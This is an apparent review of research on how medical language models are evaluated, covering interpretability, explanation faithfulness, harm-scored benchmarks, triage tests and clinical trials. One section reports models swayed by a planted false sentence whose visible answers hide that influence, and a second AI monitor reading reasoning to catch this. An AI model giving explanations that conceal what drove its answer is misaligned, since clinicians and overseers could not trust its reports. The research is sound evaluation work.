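In the medical example, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea and high blood pressure. The researchers had the model name one other symptom it would ask about. Its two most likely answers were vision problems and protein in her urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that was not mentioned in the question.

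According to the graph, the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, which in turn activated features for other signs that would help to confirm it. The symptoms also activated features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, which can cause pain in the same place. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the features for its other signs switched off. The model then became most likely to ask whether the woman had lost her appetite, which is a common symptom of gallbladder problems.

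The model represented a disease that nobody had named, and that representation affected what it asked next. This is good evidence that it had learned more than to put the word "vision" after words like "pregnant" and "headache". It is also at least part of what "understanding" means here.

The example has serious limits. It is a textbook case of pre-eclampsia, which a model should have seen often, and a trace of one answer can't show how often the model is right. The method traces only part of what the model does, and the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graph also doesn't show whether the model represents anything about how the disease damages the body. A model could simply link symptoms to the name of a disease, and the name to other symptoms. That would be enough to ask a good question about this patient, but perhaps not to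 recognise an unusual case.

### Right answers with doubtful explanations

Few hospitals could trace a model's features, but a doctor can read the explanation that comes with an answer. The explanation helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested this with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model gave an answer and listed the clinical concepts behind it, usually five. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the concept as a real cause of the original answer. For example, if a model listed the flight as a reason for recommending a scan, they would delete the flight and check whether the model still recommended one.

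Only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed this test. The rate was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). It was also lower when a model gave the same answer every time. Bolla and colleagues conclude that such a model may be relying on a stable shortcut and generating a plausible explanation afterwards.

That could be happening, but their method can't show it, because a good diagnosis often has more support than it needs. If the woman has a painful, swollen calf and has just been on a long flight, a competent doctor would send her for a scan even without knowing about the flight. The test would count the flight as a false reason, although it was a good one. Strong evidence for an answer makes any single piece of it less necessary, so correct answers to easy questions should score low on this measure even if the explanations give the model's real reasons. In the study,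 the easiest questions did have the lowest rates.

Chance may explain some of the rest. The researchers found that several models answered the same question differently on different occasions. When someone removes a concept from the question, such a model may change its answer by chance, making the concept look important. This would make inconsistent models look more faithful, which is the pattern Bolla and colleagues report. They could have corrected for it by repeating the unaltered question as many times and subtracting the changes that occurred anyway.

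It is also unclear what the researchers removed in their worked example, which involves a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. Two of the three concepts that count as real causes are "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", but these are conclusions the model drew, and neither is a finding in the case as printed. The researchers acknowledge that deleting a concept can make the question less coherent, and that the test does not directly show how the model works internally.

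A simpler part of the study is more convincing. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to reword each question three times without changing the facts. MedGemma-27B kept its original answer about 90% of the time, while OpenBioLLM-8B, a small biomedical model, did so only 49% of the time. In the newborn's case, GPT-4o-mini changed its own answer after one of the three rewordings. Phrasing alone is not a good medical reason for an answer to change, although an occasional change may occur because the rewording accidentally dropped a detail.

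### Influences that the answer leaves out

A better way to check a model's explanation is to add a reason to the question and see whether the explanation includes it. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one false sentence to each question. The sentence was either a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option or an assertion that the wrong option was correct.

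Given the bare assertion, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the suggested wrong answer 49% of the time. In a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of the visible answers did not mention the assertion, and 61% of those chose the suggested wrong option. A doctor reading one of these wrong answers would see a medical argument for it, with no sign that the assertion had prompted it.

The reasoning that a model writes before its visible answer mentioned the planted sentence much more often, in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the type of sentence. A second AI that read an open model's full reasoning, with guidance on what to look for, caught 78% of corrupted decisions at a false alarm rate of 5%. It caught at most 32% from visible answers alone. The companies behind the most advanced models usually withhold the full reasoning, so a hospital that uses these models would have to rely on the less informative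 text.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also studied 40 cases in which a small open model followed the false sentence without ever mentioning it. They cut off its reasoning at various points, added each fragment to a copy of the question without the false sentence, and had the model finish the answer 30 times. If the model still tended towards the wrong option, the fragment must have carried the influence. The wrong option became the more likely outcome about a third of the way through the reasoning after made-up evidence, and about 70% of the way through after a bare assertion. The influence was therefore present in reasoning that looked independent. The later rise may partly reflect models' normal tendency to settle on an answer near the end, and the researchers had no unaffected reasoning to compare it with.

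A model can also reach the right diagnosis without doing the earlier work well. Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* (2026) describes a study of 21 models by Rao and colleagues. When given all the relevant information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but the models consistently did poorly at the earlier stage of listing the diagnoses that could explain a patient's symptoms. The safety of the woman with the sore calf depends on that list, because nobody will order the scan unless they have thought of a clot.

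### When models agree with each other

A hospital might try to catch mistakes by asking several models the same question and trusting the answer if they agree. Bolla and colleagues compared all 15 pairs of their six models and found that a typical pair gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. They warn that two models may agree on an answer for different reasons.

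The overlap between models is very low. Two lists of five concepts with one in common would score 11%. But each model's own lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% when it answered the same question repeatedly, so much of the difference between models may come from which concepts a model happens to mention or how it words them. The study gives little reason to think that reasoning differs more between two models than between one model's repeated answers. It does show that a short list of reasons is an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer.

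Two models' agreement would still have some value even if their reasons differed. If one doctor suspects a clot because of the swelling and another because of the flight, their agreement may be more reassuring than if both had relied on the same clue. It is more worrying when models agree because they learned the same mistake.

Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 questions that all twelve models in their main comparison got wrong. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. The models may share errors, or the official answers may be faulty. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 review the official answers without seeing the models' choices, then had a second reviewer try to defend each answer Claude had criticised. For 59 of the 94 questions, both reviews rejected the official answer as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than an alternative.

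So a majority of these apparent shared mistakes may be errors in the exam. But the reviewer was also a language model, and it could make the same mistakes as the twelve models it was checking. The researchers have released the questions so that clinicians can determine which answers are correct. Until they do, unanimous agreement among models is a good reason to recheck an official answer, but not to overrule it.

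### Is matching without understanding a matter of degree?

The Glianorex exam shows that a model can beat doctors on a medical test without knowing the answers. This is a weakness of multiple-choice exams, but it can't explain every match with doctors. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, for example, the emergency records came with no answer options, and o1 still listed the right diagnosis more often than two attending physicians. The pre-eclampsia example also doesn't prove that a model understands medicine in general, because the same model could represent one disease well internally and have only a crude rule for another.

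The extent to which a model's agreement with clinicians depends on understanding therefore probably varies by model and by disease. Models have had the most chance to learn something useful about common diseases with typical symptoms, but shortcuts also work best on these diseases, so ordinary test cases are a poor way to tell whether a model is relying on understanding or a shortcut.

An evaluator could test whether a model diagnosing blood clots in the leg has only learned to react to long flights. She could take 100 vignettes that mention a long flight and replace it with a month in a leg cast, which also raises the risk of clots. She could then add a long flight to 100 cases where the leg pain has another obvious cause, such as a fresh burn. A model that only reacts to flights would miss clots in the first set and raise false alarms in the second. Doctors would have to answer both sets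 too, since some of them may also think of clots only when a patient mentions a flight.

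## Tests that score harm instead of agreement

Some newer tests score medical AI by how much harm its advice could do. Experts rate how badly each recommendation or omission could hurt a patient, so the score depends on how serious the mistakes are as well as how many there are.

### How NOHARM counts errors

Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and a research network called ARISE built NOHARM from electronic consultations at Stanford's hospitals and clinics. In each one, a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question about a real patient, and the specialist replies after reading the patient's records. They started with 16,399 exchanges and kept 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. They used a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved it.

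The researchers then asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions in each case. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. For the woman with the sore calf, the list might include an ultrasound today, a blood thinner, a calf massage and a scan of her spine. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action on a nine-point scale without seeing each other's ratings. The scale covers whether the action is likely to do more good than harm, and how severe the harm would be if the doctor made the wrong choice.

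An AI can err on this test by recommending something harmful, such as massaging a calf that may contain a clot (an error of commission), or by leaving out something the patient needs, such as the ultrasound (an error of omission). An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it counts as moderate at most, so the test probably undercounts severe errors.

The simplest result is the share of cases with at least one severe error. An earlier version of the study also calculated a safety score that deducted 1 point for a mild error, 5 for a moderate one and 25 for a severe one, up to 25 per case. Five moderate errors therefore lowered the score as much as one severe error. That weighting is debatable, but the top five models stayed much the same when the researchers tried similar weights.

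### Most severe errors are omissions

The latest version, from July 2026, covers 20 general language models and four tools built for clinicians. It describes the test as 1,100 tasks but uses the same 4,249 rated actions. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the general models made severe errors in 8.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, did so in 2.9% to 5.4%, and the differences among them could be due to chance.

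Figures for individual models come from the earlier version, which tested older models. PPC Land, a news site, reports 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 13.1 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 40.1 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. A model can make several severe errors in one case, so each model's figure is higher than its share of cases with a severe error, which was at most 22.2% in that version.

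More than 80% of the severe errors in the latest version were omissions. Another test, *IatroBench* (2026), also found that all six models it tested did worse on omissions than on commissions. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for commissions on the test's harm scale. Opus, an Anthropic model, did the scoring and was also one of the six. It received the best omission score, which may partly reflect AI judges' tendency to favour their own answers.

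Omissions are hard for a reader to notice. If the woman asks about her sore calf and the chatbot recommends rest, fluids and gentle stretching, a fact-checker might find nothing false in the reply unless they knew it should have mentioned a clot. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who co-chairs Doximity's programme for checking AI answers, told Lazarus that omissions should be "brought as close to zero as possible" (*A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI*, 2026). But a tool could achieve this by recommending every possible test, so its errors of commission, such as unnecessary tests, also have to stay low.

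The earlier version of NOHARM measured this trade-off. It gave each model a "restraint" score, the share of its recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than of uncertain value. The safest models had moderate restraint. OpenAI's models tended to be the most restrained and were less safe than the other models on average. A prompt that encouraged GPT-5 to recommend more made it safer, but the same approach made Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot, less safe.

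The researchers also scored a hypothetical system that reassures every patient and recommends nothing else. It had more potential for harm than any of the language models. Harm scoring therefore penalises the kind of system that can reach 98% agreement when emergencies are rare.

### Do ordinary test scores predict safety?

In the earlier version, a model's score on general AI benchmarks didn't reliably predict how safe its advice was. Neither did its size, its age or whether its developer had trained it to reason at length. Shen, Wu and Yu found something similar in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026). They tested seven models that did about equally well on tidy cases. When they added the clutter of real patients' stories, the models' scores for picking out the relevant facts differed almost eightfold.

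Palmer describes two comparisons of clinical tools with general models that gave opposite rankings. In June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health published a comparison of general models with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate's Expert AI, on 500 multiple-choice questions, 500 conversations from HealthBench and 100 questions that NYU doctors had asked a chatbot at work. The clinical tools did worse on all three sets. A month later, the clinical tools in NOHARM did better than every general model.

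This suggests that a hospital shouldn't choose a tool by its exam score, but OpenEvidence was the only tool in both studies. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, also argues that the general models had already been trained on the public questions. That can't explain their lead on the 100 private questions, though the company says the NYU researchers didn't explain how they chose those questions. In a third study, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to three general models on more than 600 questions that the company had supplied. The choice of questions may therefore explain the reversal just as well as the switch from scoring accuracy to scoring harm.

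### Labelling each wrong answer by its danger

Measuring accuracy and safety on the same questions gives a cleaner comparison. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this with RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist labelled an option as a high-risk error if acting on it could plausibly lead to real harm, a delay or serious mismanagement. A second radiologist, from outside the study, labelled all the options without seeing the first labels.

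If the sore calf were caused by a blood clot, answering "muscle strain" would be a high-risk error. Answering with a clot in a neighbouring vein might be wrong but harmless if the treatment were the same. An ordinary exam would give no credit for either answer.

The researchers tested 34 models that a hospital could run on its own computers, from very small ones to the large DeepSeek models. Each answered every question under six conditions. In one, it saw only the question and options. In another, it also saw a short explanation by a clinician that supported the right answer. Two others gave it material from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, found either by a single search or by a system that searched and reasoned in several steps. The last column here is calculated from the study's averages:

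| What the model saw | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Share of wrong answers that were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| Multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| Clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |

The clinician's explanation helped by far the most, but the clinician wrote it knowing the answer. No hospital could supply such an explanation for a patient whose diagnosis is unknown, so this result is an upper limit on what good evidence might achieve. Adding one distracting sentence to the explanation lowered accuracy only to 92.5% but raised high-risk errors by about a third, to 3.5%.

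None of the other methods came close. Giving the model as much reference text as its input could hold brought accuracy to only 74.0%. Using a model's most common answer from repeated attempts changed the averages by less than a point. Combining three models by majority vote didn't help on average, and all three sometimes chose the same wrong option.

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety can't be inferred from accuracy, but their averages support this only weakly. High-risk errors made up between 40% and 47% of wrong answers in all four rows of the table, so the number of dangerous errors mostly rose and fell with the total number of errors. The other methods improved safety less, largely because they improved accuracy less. The best evidence for the conclusion is that the multi-step search was more accurate than the single search yet led to more high-risk errors, but the difference is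 0.7 percentage points, or between one and two questions out of 200.

Two other findings are more worrying. When models saw only the question, their average confidence, meaning how consistently they gave the same answer when asked again, was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. A doctor who repeats a question to check the answer may therefore get little warning that it is dangerous. Models also tended to make high-risk errors on the same questions. More than half of them chose a high-risk option on each of the 15 worst questions, and 97% did on one of these, so switching to another model would often have produced another dangerous answer.

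### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested how well it judges urgency. Their paper in Nature Medicine, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), used 60 vignettes covering 30 medical problems, each written once with test results and examination findings and once without. The researchers sent every vignette in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender, which produced 960 replies.

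ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had independently chosen the right level for each problem, supported by medical guidelines, and then settled their differences. For half of the problems, they accepted two neighbouring levels. For a swollen calf after long-haul travel, for example, they accepted either an emergency visit or an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. On problems where both of those levels were accepted, 99.5% of ChatGPT Health's 384 replies chose one of them.

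The headline result, that the chatbot undertriaged 52% of emergencies, comes from 64 replies about only two problems. The chatbot advised too long a wait in 28 of 32 replies about a worsening asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The researchers also tested four classic emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. The chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 of those replies. Across all six problems, the undertriage rate was 17%.

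Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because six problems are too few and 16 versions of one asthma attack aren't 16 separate patients. The difference between the problems is more informative. The chatbot recognised the obvious emergencies but often missed the asthma attack, where the danger lay in what was likely to happen next.

The model's explanations show why a diagnosis score can miss undertriage. In one undertriaged case, it correctly wrote that the results were "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis", but then told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A test that compared only diagnoses would have counted that reply as correct. In an asthma case, it called the situation "unstable" and still didn't advise an emergency visit.

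An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse Today, a British publication for GPs, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product, and that the company keeps updating the model. DHInsights (2026) reports the related argument that ChatGPT Health is designed for conversations of several exchanges. The researchers did tell the chatbot to answer with a single letter, even if it would normally ask questions first.

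This objection is fair for some of the results. When a problem was minor and the vignette gave no test results, ChatGPT Health correctly advised staying at home only 4.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% when it had the results. Asking a few questions might have helped, and it may be sensible to send someone to a doctor when little is known. The objection is weaker for asthma. Thirteen of the 16 replies were wrong even when the vignette included the patient's oxygen level, breathing tests and blood gas result, which were strong evidence of danger.

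### An older test on patients' questions

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on 222 questions of the kind people type into a search engine, such as "How do you fix numbness?" They collected the answers in late 2024, so the models are now old. Physicians marked each answer as acceptable or problematic and tagged the problems, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

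Claude had the lowest share of problematic answers, 21.6%, and Llama the highest, 43.2%. The physicians considered 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, and 13% each of GPT-4o's and Llama's. An answer counted as unsafe if part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. One of the researchers' examples is advice to drink salty broth during an illness, which could hurt a newborn.

The study had separate tags for answers that left out critical information or failed to ask a critical question. An answer about a child's fever would fall under missing information if it didn't say that a feverish baby under three months needs emergency care. Under NOHARM, the same gap would probably be a severe omission. The 5% to 13% may therefore leave out some of the most dangerous answers, depending on how often the physicians also tagged such gaps as unsafe. Only one physician judged each question. No doctors answered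 the questions themselves, so the study can't show whether a doctor would have done better replying to the same short messages.

### Are harm ratings just another kind of agreement?

Critics can object that all these tests still compare an AI with expert opinion. A specialist who says that skipping a scan could cause severe harm is giving an opinion, just like one who recommends a scan today. The NOHARM researchers accept that their ratings depend on agreement among experts and reflect practice at academic medical centres.

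Harm tests can still depend on expert judgement, which matters most when the experts share a mistake. In the 1990s, a panel might well have rated opioids as appropriate for long-term pain, and a harm test based on its ratings would have penalised an AI for not recommending them. Replacing the doctors with AI judges doesn't solve the problem. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of language models to score harm, cites a study in which AI judges' scores had an agreement of about 0.04, barely better than chance.

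Harm ratings still contain information that an agreement score omits, because they distinguish needless scans from missed clots. They also rely on a judgement that experts may find easier than choosing the single best plan. Doctors who would treat a possible clot differently could all agree that sending the woman home with stretches is dangerous.

NOHARM's raters agreed to within the permitted three-point range 95.5% of the time on actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. This is a lenient standard on a nine-point scale, and it leaves out actions of uncertain value, where experts probably disagree more. The rule that all three raters must call an error severe is a better safeguard, because one unusually cautious specialist can't classify an error as severe alone.

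The ratings also describe potential rather than actual harm. If a model makes a severe error in 24.6% of cases, far fewer than 24.6% of patients would be severely harmed, since a doctor may notice the error or the patient may not have the feared disease. Researchers could test how well the ratings predict real harm by finding past patients whose doctors skipped an action that the panel considered essential and counting how many got worse. Even then, 100 cases are too few to reveal dangers that arise once in several thousand consultations.

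### Where NOHARM favours the AI

In the earlier version of NOHARM, ten board-certified internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the 100 cases. They could search the internet and medical references but couldn't use AI. The best model scored higher than the physicians on safety, and the average model was more likely than they were to include every highly appropriate action.

Some of this advantage may come from the test's design. The cases are questions that a primary care doctor had already decided to send to a specialist, so they are hard for generalists almost by definition, and in practice a generalist would have the specialist's answer. The list of possible actions was also written by eight language models, so a physician probably got no credit for a good idea that none of them had suggested, and the AI lost no points for missing it.

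Penalising omissions also favours long answers, the same problem that allenlimd raised about the 89% management score. Recommending needless tests lowers the score little by comparison, because the raters ignored financial cost and the safety score didn't penalise actions of uncertain value. But length can't fully explain the results. In the earlier version, models that recommended more actions didn't make fewer harmful errors overall, and in the latest one, adding a length penalty barely changed the rankings.

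The latest version includes a larger comparison, in which researchers randomly assigned 101 US generalist physicians to use GPT-5.4, a tool of their choice or conventional resources. Those with AI did better than those without it but scored below many of the AI systems working alone, often because they left out good advice the AI had given them. The researchers calculated that the physicians would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI, if they had added that advice to their own answers.

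## Trials and clinic studies with real people

In an agreement study, someone gives the model the relevant facts and scores its reply. A patient at home has to work out which facts to mention and then decide what to do about the answer. A doctor who consults a model also has to decide whether to believe it. Several recent trials include these steps, and their results often differ greatly from the model's score when tested alone.

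### The Oxford trial

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a randomised trial published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and another about a new mother who is always exhausted and out of breath. Participants answered as if they were the patient, saying what might be wrong and what they should do, such as see a GP or go to hospital.

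The trial had 1,298 participants in the UK, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

When tested without a person involved, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. The Global Filipino Magazine's *People using AI for symptom checks often get the diagnosis wrong* reports that people using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. These people did no better than the control group on either measure.

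For safety, choosing the right action matters more than naming the condition, because someone who calls an ambulance for a bleed in the brain doesn't need to know what it's called. Most coverage emphasised the 60-point gap in naming the condition. The gap in choosing the right action was only 12 points, mainly because the models did badly on their own too. Even with perfect communication between the models and their users, people would still have chosen the wrong action 44% of the time.

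The conversations lost information in both directions. Participants often didn't know which details to give the model. The models gave very different answers to slightly different wordings of a question. Their replies tended to mix good and bad suggestions, and participants struggled to tell them apart. If a chatbot lists a strained muscle, a cramp and a blood clot, the woman with the sore calf still has to decide which to act on.

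Small losses at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that people mention the important facts 60% of the time, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and people pick that condition out of the reply 60% of the time. Only about 34% of people will end up with the right condition (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6), ignoring those who would have got it without help. Improving the model's medical knowledge would barely help these users, because even if the model were right every time, only 36% of them would get the right answer.

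The trial found that access to these chatbots didn't help people more than their usual sources did. Rebecca Payne, the GP who was the trial's lead medical practitioner, concluded that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". That may be true, but no group consulted a physician, so the trial can't show how chatbot users would have compared with people who rang their doctor.

The participants also weren't ill. A person in pain might try harder to describe it, or might leave out more because nobody has written the symptoms down for them. As heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* points out, the three models are no longer current. A newer chatbot that asked about travel before answering could recover some of the missing facts, but only a test with real users would show how many.

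### Doctors who use a chatbot

The first well-known trial of doctors using a model had disappointing results, even though doctors should get more out of a model than the public does, because they know which facts matter and can judge a reply. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 couldn't have seen them in training. All the physicians could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4.

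Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in gave points for the final diagnosis, plausible alternatives, the findings for and against each one, and sensible next steps. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt that the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

As in the Oxford study, the model did well, but giving it to the doctors barely helped them. The reason isn't known. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions as possible explanations, but notes that the trial tested none of them. Inexperience is also plausible, since sixteen of the 25 physicians with GPT-4 had used such chatbots less than once a month, and five had never used one.

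Some of the model's lead may also come from the scoring. Physicians had to type out the evidence for and against three diagnoses and spent about nine minutes on a typical case, while a model can fill in every box in seconds. The size of the lead is uncertain too. GPT-4 answered the six cases three times, and the confidence interval for its advantage over physicians working without it runs from 2 to 30 percentage points. For physicians given GPT-4, the interval for the benefit runs from −4 to 8 points, which rules out a large improvement but not a modest one.

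Later results are more favourable. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a second trial from the same group, 92 physicians decided what to do next in five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored a little over 6 points higher on average than those without it. Physicians using GPT-4 had a median score of 41%, almost the same as the 42% for GPT-4 alone. o1-preview later scored 89% on the same cases.

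The benefit can be very large when the user knows little about the subject. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which 68 students took part. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis and none of the others did. Oxford's participants knew even less medicine and gained nothing. The students may have benefited because they had enough training to tell the model what mattered and to recognise a good answer.

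Better models haven't closed the gap completely. In the NOHARM comparison from July 2026, physicians with AI still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. A hospital therefore can't assume that its doctors will do as well as the model they use. Doctors may still catch some of the model's mistakes, but these trials mostly report average scores, which don't show how often a doctor caught a dangerous suggestion.

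### An AI safety check in Kenyan clinics

A doctor might not consult a chatbot when a case looks simple. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that runs automatically. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. While an officer types notes, AI Consult sends them to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can overrule it.

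*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits.

Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, and 10% fewer in ordering tests. This implies that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 50%. If the ratings are right, roughly one visit in 14 had a treatment error that the tool would have prevented.

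The benefit depended heavily on what clinicians did with the alerts. At first, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as those who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then coached its staff, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% afterwards. Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its instructions during the first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. But the underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, and an agreement study of GPT-4o couldn't have predicted either reduction in errors.

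The physicians rated notes, not patients, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may be an improvement in record-keeping. When Korom and colleagues had language models rate the visits, the models mostly found a larger benefit than the physicians did, possibly because clinicians had spent weeks learning to write notes that a language model would rate well. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

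Penda's staff also filed 12 safety reports about patients who were or might have been harmed. Reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two patients died, one in each group. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician in the group without the tool. It was running silently and had flagged the danger, but the clinician couldn't see its output. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saw a clinician who did have the tool. It recommended oxygen, but this happened early in the rollout, when red alerts didn't always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In three other cases, the tool missed a problem, such as a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

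### Did the patients do better?

In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' own reports can also mislead. Patients who received a drug that the raters considered inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere, presumably because they were pleased to be given something.

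In June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial designed to measure patients' outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts then judged that treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

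Before adjustment, treatment failed slightly less often in the control group than in the AI group. But one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the control group's, so differences between clinics could distort this comparison. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have had no effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that it prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused up to one.

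The notes clearly improved, as they had in the earlier study. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of them rating a diagnosis or treatment plan as appropriate were about 70% higher with the tool. The tool cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

The two studies suggest that expert ratings of error are a poor guide to how many patients come to harm. Physicians found a treatment error in about half of all visits in the first study, but treatment failed for about 2% of patients in the second, which ran in almost the same clinics and began four days after the first ended. Most coughs and fevers get better whatever the clinician does, so a tool can correct thousands of mistakes and change very few outcomes within two weeks.

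Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs that came with red alerts. They judged 92% to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers could reject unsafe advice, but they weren't very reliable judges of the tool's advice. They followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts thought that only 28% of these decisions were justified. Since most of the advice was good, the usual mistake was probably to ignore some of it, but officers who often disregard good advice can't be relied on to reject bad advice.

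Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe, and independent reviewers linked none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to it. They also warn that the lack of a difference between the groups isn't evidence that care with the tool is as safe as care without it, because the trial was too small to detect rare harms. That warning is more careful than calling the tool safe. The trial provides good evidence that the tool doesn't often cause serious harm when a clinician makes the final decision, but little evidence about harms that affect one patient in several thousand.

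### A chatbot that interviews patients

Google's AMIE takes over the part of the conversation that went wrong in Oxford by asking the questions, summarising the patient's answers and inviting corrections before suggesting possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. Each patient had booked an urgent appointment and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. The doctor was meant to receive the transcript and a summary before the visit.

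A physician watched every chat live and could stop it for any of four reasons: a risk of immediate harm to anyone, serious distress, possible clinical harm from the conversation, or a request from the patient. No chat had to be stopped. Supervisors commented on three occasions, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the results as they stood in October, reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats.

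This is encouraging evidence that no set of vignettes could provide, because real patients described their symptoms in their own words and AMIE had to find out the rest. Reviewers rated its history-taking favourably in nearly every case. But a chat could finish without being stopped and still contain a dangerous omission if the supervising doctor missed it too. The absence of stops therefore partly measures whether that doctor agreed with the AI.

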